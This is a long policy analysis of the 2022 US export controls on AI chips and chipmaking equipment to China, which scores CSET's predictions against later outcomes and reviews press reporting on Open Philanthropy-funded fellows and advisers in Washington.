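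Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the real aim was economic. He told The Wire China that the military explanation was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argues that China's army will get the AI it wants whatever happens to Nvidia's sales, so the controls mostly affect ordinary businesses and consumers. Ball did not help write the 2022 rule, and his argument is more about its effects than about what officials intended.

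In May 2023, The Japan Times reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had "a second agenda: arms control". In theory, a shortage of chips would slow China's development of AI weapons and give governments time to agree on rules. Those rules might eventually guard against autonomous killer robots and computers that "lock out their human creators".

Of these accounts, only this one connects the chip controls to people losing control of AI. It dates from six months after ChatGPT's release, when such fears had become common, and may reflect what officials thought by then. In the interviews above, none of the four officials gives accidents or loss of control as a reason for the 2022 rule. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he took existential risks seriously but found them "imponderable" and concentrated on more concrete ones.

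There is good evidence that the officials believed AI would be powerful, but not that they feared it would be dangerous in itself. They could have come to that belief without CSET. Buchanan traces his conviction to a 2020 paper on scaling laws, by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, and to the release of GPT-3 a few months afterwards.

### Which parts would have happened anyway

The US would very likely have imposed some form of controls on chipmaking equipment anyway. The first Trump administration had already begun them, and China's military use of chips gave any later administration a reason to continue. Without CSET's research, officials might have kept adding companies to the Entity List or settled for a looser limit, and they would have needed longer to work out which machines mattered.

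The general ban on AI chips would probably not have come by October 2022 without this group of officials. No earlier control had gone so far. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that the ban was "one of the biggest surprises" in the rule. A more conventional administration could have restricted supercomputers and buyers with military ties, as the government had done with Phytium, and let other Chinese companies keep buying the chips.

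It is hard to credit or blame the published research for the ban. The papers advised against it, but some of the people who wrote them later helped bring it about in government. Their shared conviction about computing power and their access to Sullivan mattered more than their published recommendations.

Events in 2025 offer a rough test of how far the ban depended on who was in office. The second Trump administration closed the technology directorate that Sullivan had created. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but reversed that decision in the summer and later agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. But its AI plan called for tighter controls on components for chipmaking machines. Sullivan said he had expected the new administration to keep the chip restrictions and was surprised when it loosened them.

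The test is imperfect because Trump also wanted a trade deal and Nvidia's chief executive could appeal to him directly. Still, it suggests that support for equipment controls was broader than support for the chip ban.

The timing of the controls was the part of the decision most likely to have been different. Officials hurried to act before the H100 went on sale because they expected AI to improve quickly. After ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, almost any administration would have faced calls to keep the best AI chips from China, so a ban might have followed in 2023 or 2024. By then Chinese companies could have bought large numbers of H100s.

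AI became a reason for controls partly independently of CSET. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Congress created the AI Commission the following year. The government would probably have mentioned military AI in any large restriction on Chinese chips.

The more specific idea, that the quantity of chips would decide who had the best AI, was still unusual outside AI companies. It also fits the rule's design. If officials had only wanted to hinder weapons laboratories, they could have relied on the controls on supercomputers and listed organisations. A limit on sales to everyone makes sense if they were also worried about commercial AI models or had given up on telling civilian buyers from military ones, and both seem to have been true.

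### Do such controls make AI safer?

Effective altruists disagree about whether the controls were good for AI safety. Some accept that CSET contributed a great deal to them, and say that whether this was good depends on one's view of AI risk. Others remember CSET as a calming influence on Washington. Its early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than many officials believed, and they hoped that correcting this belief would reduce the pressure to race. Some of the same people also supported export controls, whose effect on the rivalry is less clear.

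The best argument for the controls is that a larger lead gives people time to be careful. If two developers are almost level, either one can lose its place by stopping for a few months to test a dangerous system, but a developer two years ahead can stop that long and keep its lead. If fewer organisations have enough chips to train the most powerful models, there are also fewer that could cause an accident and fewer that have to agree on rules. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that China has the engineers, the electricity and the capital, and that without the controls the United States would be in "a much tighter race".

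The argument works only if the leader uses its time well. Buchanan, who defends the controls as a way to gain time, said that if the country wastes that time "we get zero points". He was talking about how quickly the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI, but the same is true of safety. American companies also compete with one another, and a lead over China gives none of them a reason to slow down for the others. Open Philanthropy made a related point in 2019, when it warned against the single-minded pursuit of superiority.

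Opponents reply that the controls may create the race they are meant to win, because a chip embargo could persuade Chinese leaders to race if they were not already doing so. Transformer quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI, and its government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single large project.

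That evidence can also support the controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that because Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make little sense for them to commit everything to scale. China's restraint may therefore be partly a result of the controls.

Talk of a race does seem to make cooperation harder. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its action plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. But the complaint was about the plan's language, and a government could restrict chips without describing AI as a race.

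Sullivan has answered the charge that the controls provoke China. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, compared them to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that people who make this comparison usually also say the controls don't work, and that he saw a tension between the two claims. But both can be true, because a control can fail to stop China from making good chips and still convince its leaders that the United States wants to hold them down.

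Sullivan's better evidence is that the Biden administration opened a dialogue with China on AI risks while the controls were in force. The controls did not prevent such talks, although the two governments might have achieved more without the controls.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Labenz expected the controls to limit Chinese AI for some years, but was less sure of their value if AGI had not arrived by 2030, because China might have built its own chip industry by then. A delay of a few years could cover the most dangerous period if it comes soon, but if it comes later, the delay will have ended and the mistrust will remain. Chhabra told ChinaTalk in September 2025 that he expected "transformative capabilities" within three years, so the controls make sense on his assumptions. Someone who doesn't expect such capabilities until the 2040s has more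 reason to worry about the rivalry.

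## How well have the predictions behind the controls held up?

At the end of 2026, China still could not mass-produce the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it made only a small fraction as many AI chips as Nvidia. But its factories were making better chips than CSET's researchers had thought possible under strict controls, and its best AI models were only months behind America's. The researchers made five predictions between 2019 and 2021 that can now be checked, though only roughly.

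| Prediction | Made by | Result by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China could not build or maintain advanced factories without foreign machines | Khan and Flynn | Untested, because China kept getting the machines |
| China could not soon replace those machines | Khan | Right so far |
| Equipment makers would lose little revenue in the long run | Khan and Flynn | Right so far, but mainly because they kept selling to China |
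| Cutting-edge AI would be out of reach without state-of-the-art chips | Khan and Mann | Too strong as a guide to what controls could achieve |
| Banning chips before machines would speed up Chinese substitution | Flynn | Right about demand, much less so about supply |

### Why the predictions are hard to score

The predictions about factories were based on a policy that no government adopted. Khan and Flynn assumed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would all withhold machines for 45 nanometres and below, but in October 2022 the United States acted alone and set its limit at about 16 nanometres. Chinese companies could still buy immersion lithography machines from ASML. Japan's restrictions took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, and ASML had licences to ship some of the restricted machines until the end of the year. Chinese factories used the delay to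 stock up on machines.

The American rules also kept changing. In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on connection speed that Nvidia had exploited to make the A800. A chip that scored 4,800 or more on the calculating test now needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data, and lower limits applied to chips that were fast for their size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and so scores 2,368, just under one of the new limits of 2,400. The 2023 revision also covered more chipmaking machines, including some older immersion models.

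In December 2024 the government restricted another 24 kinds of chipmaking machine. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI chip and feed it data. Chinese companies had already stockpiled foreign HBM, and Epoch AI still counts those stocks among Huawei's sources of memory for 2026.

The government also reversed the order CSET had recommended. In a note to their 2020 paper, Khan and Flynn warned that controls on chips "may be inadvisable" until controls on chipmaking machines had limited China's factories. The United States banned the best AI chips while the machine controls still had large gaps, and the second Trump administration later allowed sales of the H20 and H200. The United States has therefore tested neither CSET's plan nor a consistent chip ban.

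### China's advanced factories

Khan and Flynn wrote that if the three countries withheld their machines, China would find it "nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced chip factories". They expected its existing factories, including SMIC's small 14-nanometre operation, to decay.

China's capacity to make advanced chips has grown instead. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025. It forecasts 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these estimates conservative. Huawei is also building its own factories, and the controls do not cover all of them.

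This growth does not refute the prediction, because SMIC relied on foreign machines. War on the Rocks reported in December 2023 that SMIC had made its 7-nanometre chips on imported deep ultraviolet lithography machines that the American controls did not bar. These machines can print finer features than they were designed for if the factory exposes each layer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects.

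A narrower prediction has fared worse. Khan and Flynn thought that the Dutch ban on EUV machines would by itself keep China from getting past 7 nanometres "for the foreseeable future". SMIC has since passed that limit, but not by a full generation. The analysis firm TechInsights described SMIC's new process as an extension of its 7-nanometre technology, with features still considerably larger than those in TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre chips. A February opinion article in RealClearMarkets, *China Has Withstood the Export Restrictions That Hold the US Back* (2026), overstated the finding by reporting that TechInsights had found a 5-nanometre SMIC chip comparable to Samsung's.

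Khan's suggestion that China might be unable to keep even its 14- or 28-nanometre factories running is also untested. He called it speculative at the time, and it depended on China losing access to repairs, which the allies' rules still partly allow.

### Replacing foreign machines

In 2021 Khan estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines, while allowing that "a surprise is possible". This prediction has held up best. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* found serious weaknesses among Chinese toolmakers.

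A partial surprise came in December 2025, when Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine could generate the necessary light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Even that would not prove Khan wrong, because a working chip is a long way from mass production. ASML needed about a decade to go from its first EUV sale to mass production. China may move faster because it knows the design works and can hire people who have built EUV machines. According to Reuters, former ASML engineers worked on the prototype. Khan and Flynn had expected few such experts to go to China, since the controls would make it illegal for American, Japanese and Dutch specialists to share their expertise there.

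China has made more progress on other machines, as Khan expected. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* says China met 13.6 percent of its need for chipmaking equipment in 2024, against a target of about 50 percent. If that figure is right, China still bought most of its equipment abroad five years after CSET first proposed cutting off the supply, though the article treats the growth of Chinese toolmakers as a failure of the controls.

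### Equipment makers' revenue

CSET predicted that equipment makers would lose sales for a couple of years and then recover, as new factories in democratic countries replaced the ones China could not build. Instead, their sales to China boomed at first. The industry association SEMI put equipment sales there at about $28 billion in 2022 and almost $50 billion in 2024. ASML's annual results show China's share of its machine sales rising from 14 percent in 2022 to about 41 percent in 2024, then falling to about a third in 2025.

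Some of this buying was stockpiling, and much of it was for factories making older chips that the controls never covered. The prediction was about how the companies would cope with losing Chinese customers. They mostly kept those customers, so their good results are weak evidence for it. It will be properly tested if China stops buying, either because its own toolmakers improve or because the allies tighten their rules. The AI boom would make the loss easier to bear, since TSMC and its rivals now want more machines too.

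### China's output of AI chips

Flynn predicted in 2020 that if the United States banned AI chips without first restricting chipmaking machines, China would invest in making its own chips. Demand for Chinese chips has grown, and Nvidia's once-dominant share of the Chinese market has collapsed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

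The chip ban was not the only cause. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and the American restrictions of 2019 and 2020 had already forced Huawei to look for a Chinese manufacturer. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to buy. If Beijing was willing to turn down American chips, the continued sales that CSET recommended might not have kept China dependent for long.

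The supply of Chinese AI chips has lagged far behind demand. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with smuggled and stockpiled memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, when the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would become the main problem.

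The shortage of memory fits poorly with CSET's analysis. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it made nothing else, so the factories that CSET most wanted to stop are no longer the tightest constraint. None of Khan's 13 options singles out memory for AI chips. The memory control that the government added in December 2024 now provides much of the restriction on China's AI chip production that CSET had expected from lithography controls.

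Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will still trail Nvidia's best. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the chip will go on sale in 2027, and that Huawei is developing its own memory and looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. The Institute for Progress (IFP), where Khan now works, expected Huawei to have no chip that matched Nvidia's H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

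Defenders of the controls conclude that they are working. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. It also expects China's shortage to get worse because Chinese demand for computing power is growing quickly. It says that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

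Smuggling makes the shortage smaller than production figures suggest, but nobody knows by how much. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huawei also obtained processors that TSMC had made for intermediaries.

These sources are hard to add up even when the number of chips is known. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Peak speed leaves out other things that matter in practice, such as how quickly a chip can read its memory. ChinaTalk also points out that the American government cannot know how China is using the chips it has without a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

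### How far behind Chinese AI models are

Khan and Mann wrote in 2020 that developing and deploying cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art chips was "virtually impossible". Estimates of the current gap between US and Chinese AI mostly compare the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese.

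The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind. Epoch AI had found that the gap on its own index of abilities averaged four months from January to May 2026.

The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's own tests two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

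The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide. All of these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released.

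Even a gap of ten months is hard to reconcile with "virtually impossible". However, besides old chips, the Chinese developers of these models had A800s, H20s, smuggled chips, chips bought before the bans and computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI judged in *Why China Isn’t About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* (2025) that China's own chips were too few, too scattered among developers and too prone to defects to train models at the largest scale.

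Khan and Mann may still be right that cutting-edge AI needs good chips, but that doesn't mean export controls could keep cutting-edge AI out of China's reach. Enough good chips got through for a few Chinese laboratories to stay close to the American ones, and those laboratories could also copy published methods and train on the outputs of American models.

Khan and Mann were writing about deploying AI as well as developing it, and a shortage of chips probably harms deployment more. A laboratory can train one strong model by concentrating its best chips on it, but serving that model to hundreds of millions of people takes far more chips. A ranking of the best models does not measure how widely a laboratory can deploy them, or show how large the gap would have been if Chinese laboratories had been free to buy as many H100s as they could afford.

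### Criticism from inside CSET

In July 2024 two CSET researchers, Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise, criticised the controls in a Foreign Affairs article written with Charles Kupchan, *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*. They accepted that the United States should hinder China's military modernisation and stay ahead economically, but argued that the controls would do little for the first aim and help with the second only for a while.

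Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan point out that most weapons use older, well-tested chips that the controls do not cover. Where China's army does need advanced chips, it needs so few that it could smuggle them. They write that 3,500 H100s, about 0.25 percent of the number Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024, could train a relatively advanced language model in 11 minutes. That estimate is much too low, because in 11 minutes the chips could do less than a fiftieth of the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020. They would need about three days to match it, which is still quick enough to support the argument.

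They expected the controls to slow the use of AI in China's wider economy once Chinese stockpiles of AI chips ran out. But they thought the effect would be temporary, because the controls were pushing Chinese companies to buy from one another. They wanted Washington to use the time gained for research into new kinds of computing, such as chips that process data with light.

Dohmen and her co-authors disagree with Khan mainly about Chinese toolmakers. In 2021 Khan expected equipment controls to set them back, because they would have fewer foreign machines to take apart and copy, and would lose their local customers as China's advanced factories closed. Dohmen's team argued that the controls would instead shift revenue from foreign companies to Chinese toolmakers, and that this money would pay for better machines.

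Which effect is stronger depends on whether the factories survive. Khan's argument held only if they closed, and they have expanded, so Chinese toolmakers have more customers than he expected and a strong reason to win their business. But some of the critics' claims were premature. They wrote that foreign equipment makers were already losing revenue as they left China, in a year when those companies' Chinese sales were at or near a record. They also thought China would "before long" be able to make the machines for advanced chips, but more than two years later it still could not mass-produce the most important one.

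Two CSIS papers give similarly mixed assessments. *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the controls limit China's production of next-generation chips but reduce American companies' market share. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says that keeping the most advanced chip technology from China makes sense for national security, but that restrictions alone are not enough when China has responded with an all-out effort to do without foreign suppliers.

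## What have journalists reported about the funding ties?

Since 2023, journalists have traced many grants, fellowships and job moves that connect Open Philanthropy to the government offices that make US AI policy. Most of their reporting covers rules for American AI companies, and only a small part covers chips. The records most relevant to the October 2022 controls show how Ben Buchanan moved from CSET to the White House, and the Washington Examiner reported on them only in April 2026.

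### Politico on the Horizon fellows

Brendan Bordelon covered the funding ties in a series for the political news organisation Politico. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, he reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical expertise in temporary policy jobs. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows in 2022.

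Bordelon drew on interviews, Horizon's website, Open Philanthropy's published grants and an email from a RAND researcher. These sources provide strong evidence of where the fellows worked. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees.

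The evidence about what the fellows did there is much weaker. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that they would help with "drafting legislation", and photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. But Bordelon did not trace any part of a bill to a fellow. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that he decided policy himself and that senior aides supervised his fellow. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow did little work on AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

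Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Bordelon found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the foundation valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. The foundation seems to have hoped for, but not required, applicants who shared its concerns.

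Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. The AI Commission had also complained that the Commerce Department lacked technical staff.

Bordelon also described Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, CSET and CNAS, and its personal and financial links to OpenAI and Anthropic. CSET replied that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. CNAS said it took no institutional positions on policy. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said it also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophic risks, and denied that it or its grantees wanted to make money from AI policy.

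The article's most specific evidence of an attempt to influence Congress is the email from RAND researcher Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million, Alstott sent a detailed plan for licensing AI development to several members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. It also said that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect its recommendations.

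Alstott's licences, like the other rules discussed in the article, covered developing advanced AI, not selling chips abroad. The article does not mention export controls. It comes closest to chips when a Senate committee aide says that a fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. The fellows are also unlikely to have shaped the original chip rule, because Biden had approved the policy by early 2022, the year Open Philanthropy set aside the money for the first group.

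Other journalists also treated AI regulation and chip controls as separate stories. A few days after Bordelon's article appeared, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised it in a Fortune newsletter. The same newsletter reported that the government was about to tighten the chip controls, but did not connect this to Open Philanthropy. Jacobin made that connection the same year.

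### RAND and Biden's executive order

In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. The order required companies developing powerful AI models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Companies also had to report any large computing cluster they acquired. That rule applied to companies' own machines and did not restrict exports.

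Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed Bordelon about the story. Some of the RAND staff who shaped the order had come from the Biden administration the year before. Bordelon had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which other RAND employees raised concerns about RAND's AI work. Some worried that since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy.

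How much RAND contributed to drafting the order is disputed. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on reporting by AI companies. He also cited a RAND spokesperson, who said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

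Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. This shows that Alstott and the White House agreed, but not who persuaded whom. He had recently worked there, so he and his former colleagues may have formed these views together.

The recording is good evidence that some RAND employees were worried, but it does not establish that the grants changed RAND's conclusions. RAND maintained that they had not. Schreckinger asked Bordelon what the problem was if funders did not dictate recommendations. Bordelon replied that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the subject it wanted studied, but that its money was hard to refuse. As a result, he said, many think tanks worked on the same subject, and people who doubted its importance became reluctant to criticise a major funder on the record. He also said that even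 critics thought most effective altruists sincerely believed in the danger.

Bordelon did not name anyone who had stayed silent, so his account of a "chilling effect" is hard to check. But a think tank's promise of independence does not rule out this form of influence. A funder can increase the amount of research on a question without choosing the answer. Open Philanthropy's launch grant to CSET worked somewhat like this, since it set broad subjects but did not mention chips.

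### Cruz's letters and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Cruz had begun looking into the same network in July 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced letters to the Commerce Department and three other agencies. He asked whether outside organisations were using arrangements under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to pay for the staff who carried out the executive order.

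The Act lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a university, a state or local government, or an approved non-profit. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, explains the rules in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The employee must have worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days. The agency and the organisation sign an agreement for up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more. OPM does not have to approve the agreement. Afterwards, the employee can return to the old job or a similar one.

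The federal agency can pay all, some or none of the employee's salary. If the lending organisation pays, its donors may in effect be funding a government job. If the agency pays, taxpayers bear the cost, even if a university still issues the employee's pay. In either case, federal conflict-of-interest laws bar the employee from taking part in any matter in which the lending organisation has a financial interest.

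Outsiders can rarely find out how many officials work under such agreements or who pays them. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) cites a 2022 report in which the Government Accountability Office praised the programme's flexibility but found that the Office of Personnel Management did not know how often agencies used it.

Cruz relied heavily on journalism for his specific examples. In the footnotes to his letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cites Bordelon's October article for the critics' concerns and other Politico reporting for the claim that Eric Schmidt was using the programme to fund his associates' jobs in the White House science office. He cites the New York Post, a conservative tabloid, for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce.

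Cruz concluded from these examples that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. But the two funders he cited were wealthy individuals, not companies. In his later letter to Matheny, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is wrong, because Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

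In his letter to the Commerce Department, Cruz discussed staffing for the department's technology, telecommunications and standards work. He did not mention chip controls, although the department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes them. He objected to the regulation of American AI developers, which he thought would protect large companies from competition. In his letter to Matheny, he also accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media.

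### The Washington Examiner on Horizon and export controls

In late 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which cites Horizon's own profiles of two fellows who had worked on chip policy. One had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee on "supporting export controls". The other was a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security who studied whether export controls could reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Both later received offers to stay in government.

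The data scientist's case links Open Philanthropy's money to the office that writes the chip rules. The topic of the fellow's research also shows that someone in that office connected export controls with catastrophic risk, a motive that the officials behind the 2022 rule have not given. But the profile describes only research and does not mention drafting a rule.

The article is less convincing about Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the best chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's relationship with China. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill, and Banks's office did not answer. Banks could easily have wanted such a bill without a fellow's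 advice, since chip controls had wide support in both parties.

The Washington Examiner also reported that Moskovitz and Tuna gave Horizon $11.8 million through Good Ventures in 2023, about four times the original grant from Open Philanthropy. Horizon and Open Philanthropy had declined to discuss the couple's funding in detail with Politico. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others at think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

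Horizon replied that it took no policy positions, that its fellows and donors held a range of political views, and that the host offices decided what fellows worked on. An unnamed person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

The article also quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". In the same sentence he mentioned an important White House action expected the following week, almost certainly the executive order on AI. The government had just revised its chip controls, so he probably meant that revision. The remark is better evidence of RAND's influence on chip policy than anything in Politico's October article, but it probably concerns the 2023 rule rather than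 the original controls. Matheny also had some reason to exaggerate, since he was telling his own staff about their achievements.

### How Buchanan moved from CSET to the White House

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, who was in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help develop the administration's AI policies. Buchanan was running CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity at the time.

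While Buchanan worked at the White House, Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Cruz's objection to donors paying government salaries therefore does not apply to him, although he had come from a think tank that depended on one donor. The Horizon fellows' salaries, by contrast, were funded by Horizon.

Buchanan's move to the White House was already public, but the article newly reported that his former director had hired him, that he had remained a Georgetown employee and that the government had repaid his salary. This confirms that personal connections helped CSET's ideas about compute reach the White House. But the article reports no advice from Buchanan on chips, and it cites the news site Semafor for its description of him as "one of the key architects" of the restrictions. It also doesn't explain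 how Khan and Chhabra, two others who moved from CSET, got their jobs.

The Examiner tries to connect Buchanan's hiring to Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. In 2025, Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration asking it to keep the export controls. That was more than two years after the October 2022 rule, so the letter is weak evidence that officials designed the rule to suit the company. The Examiner acknowledges that links to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views.

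Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethical rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and make the technology safe. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but did not print one.

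The article says that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", which is wrong if it refers to the October 2022 controls. The administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but the October 2022 controls remained in force, with later revisions. When the article appeared, companies still had to apply for a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China.

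The Examiner appears to have confused the two rules. The mistake makes it look as though Trump had ended the policy Buchanan was best known for. In fact, his administration had loosened parts of that policy but kept its basic structure.

### From critics of industry to opponents of regulation

Many of the critics Bordelon quoted in 2023 wanted the government to regulate AI companies more, or at least differently. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Both feared that licensing would protect the leading AI companies from competitors.

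The socialist magazine Jacobin complained instead that effective altruists were worsening relations with China. The Daily Beast, a left-leaning news site, later repeated the accusation that effective altruists were pushing their agenda inside RAND.

In his interview with Schreckinger, Bordelon also described growing opposition from groups that wanted less regulation, including "effective accelerationists", who expect powerful AI to be good for the world, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. These groups thought effective altruists were slowing the technology down. Cruz made a similar argument in 2024, and by 2025 so had David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Roytburg (2025), in Fortune, covered Sacks's claim that there was a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A defender of effective altruism replied that the movement only wanted to do more to prevent nuclear, biological and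 AI risks.

During 2026 these critics focused increasingly on Anthropic and groups that shared its concerns. In June the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine*, which accused Moskovitz and other donors of using "captive think tanks" to promote their views. It said Coefficient Giving had distributed $3.9 billion in grants, but that figure is close to the foundation's total spending on all its causes, so it greatly overstates the money spent on AI.

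The $43 billion in the title has a similar problem. According to the New York Post's account of the report, the donors had spent only $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the Post's article deceptive.

On 17 September, the Washington Examiner reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warned about AI (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). A week later, Axios reported that supporters of President Trump were trying to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the public face of AI "doomerism" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*).

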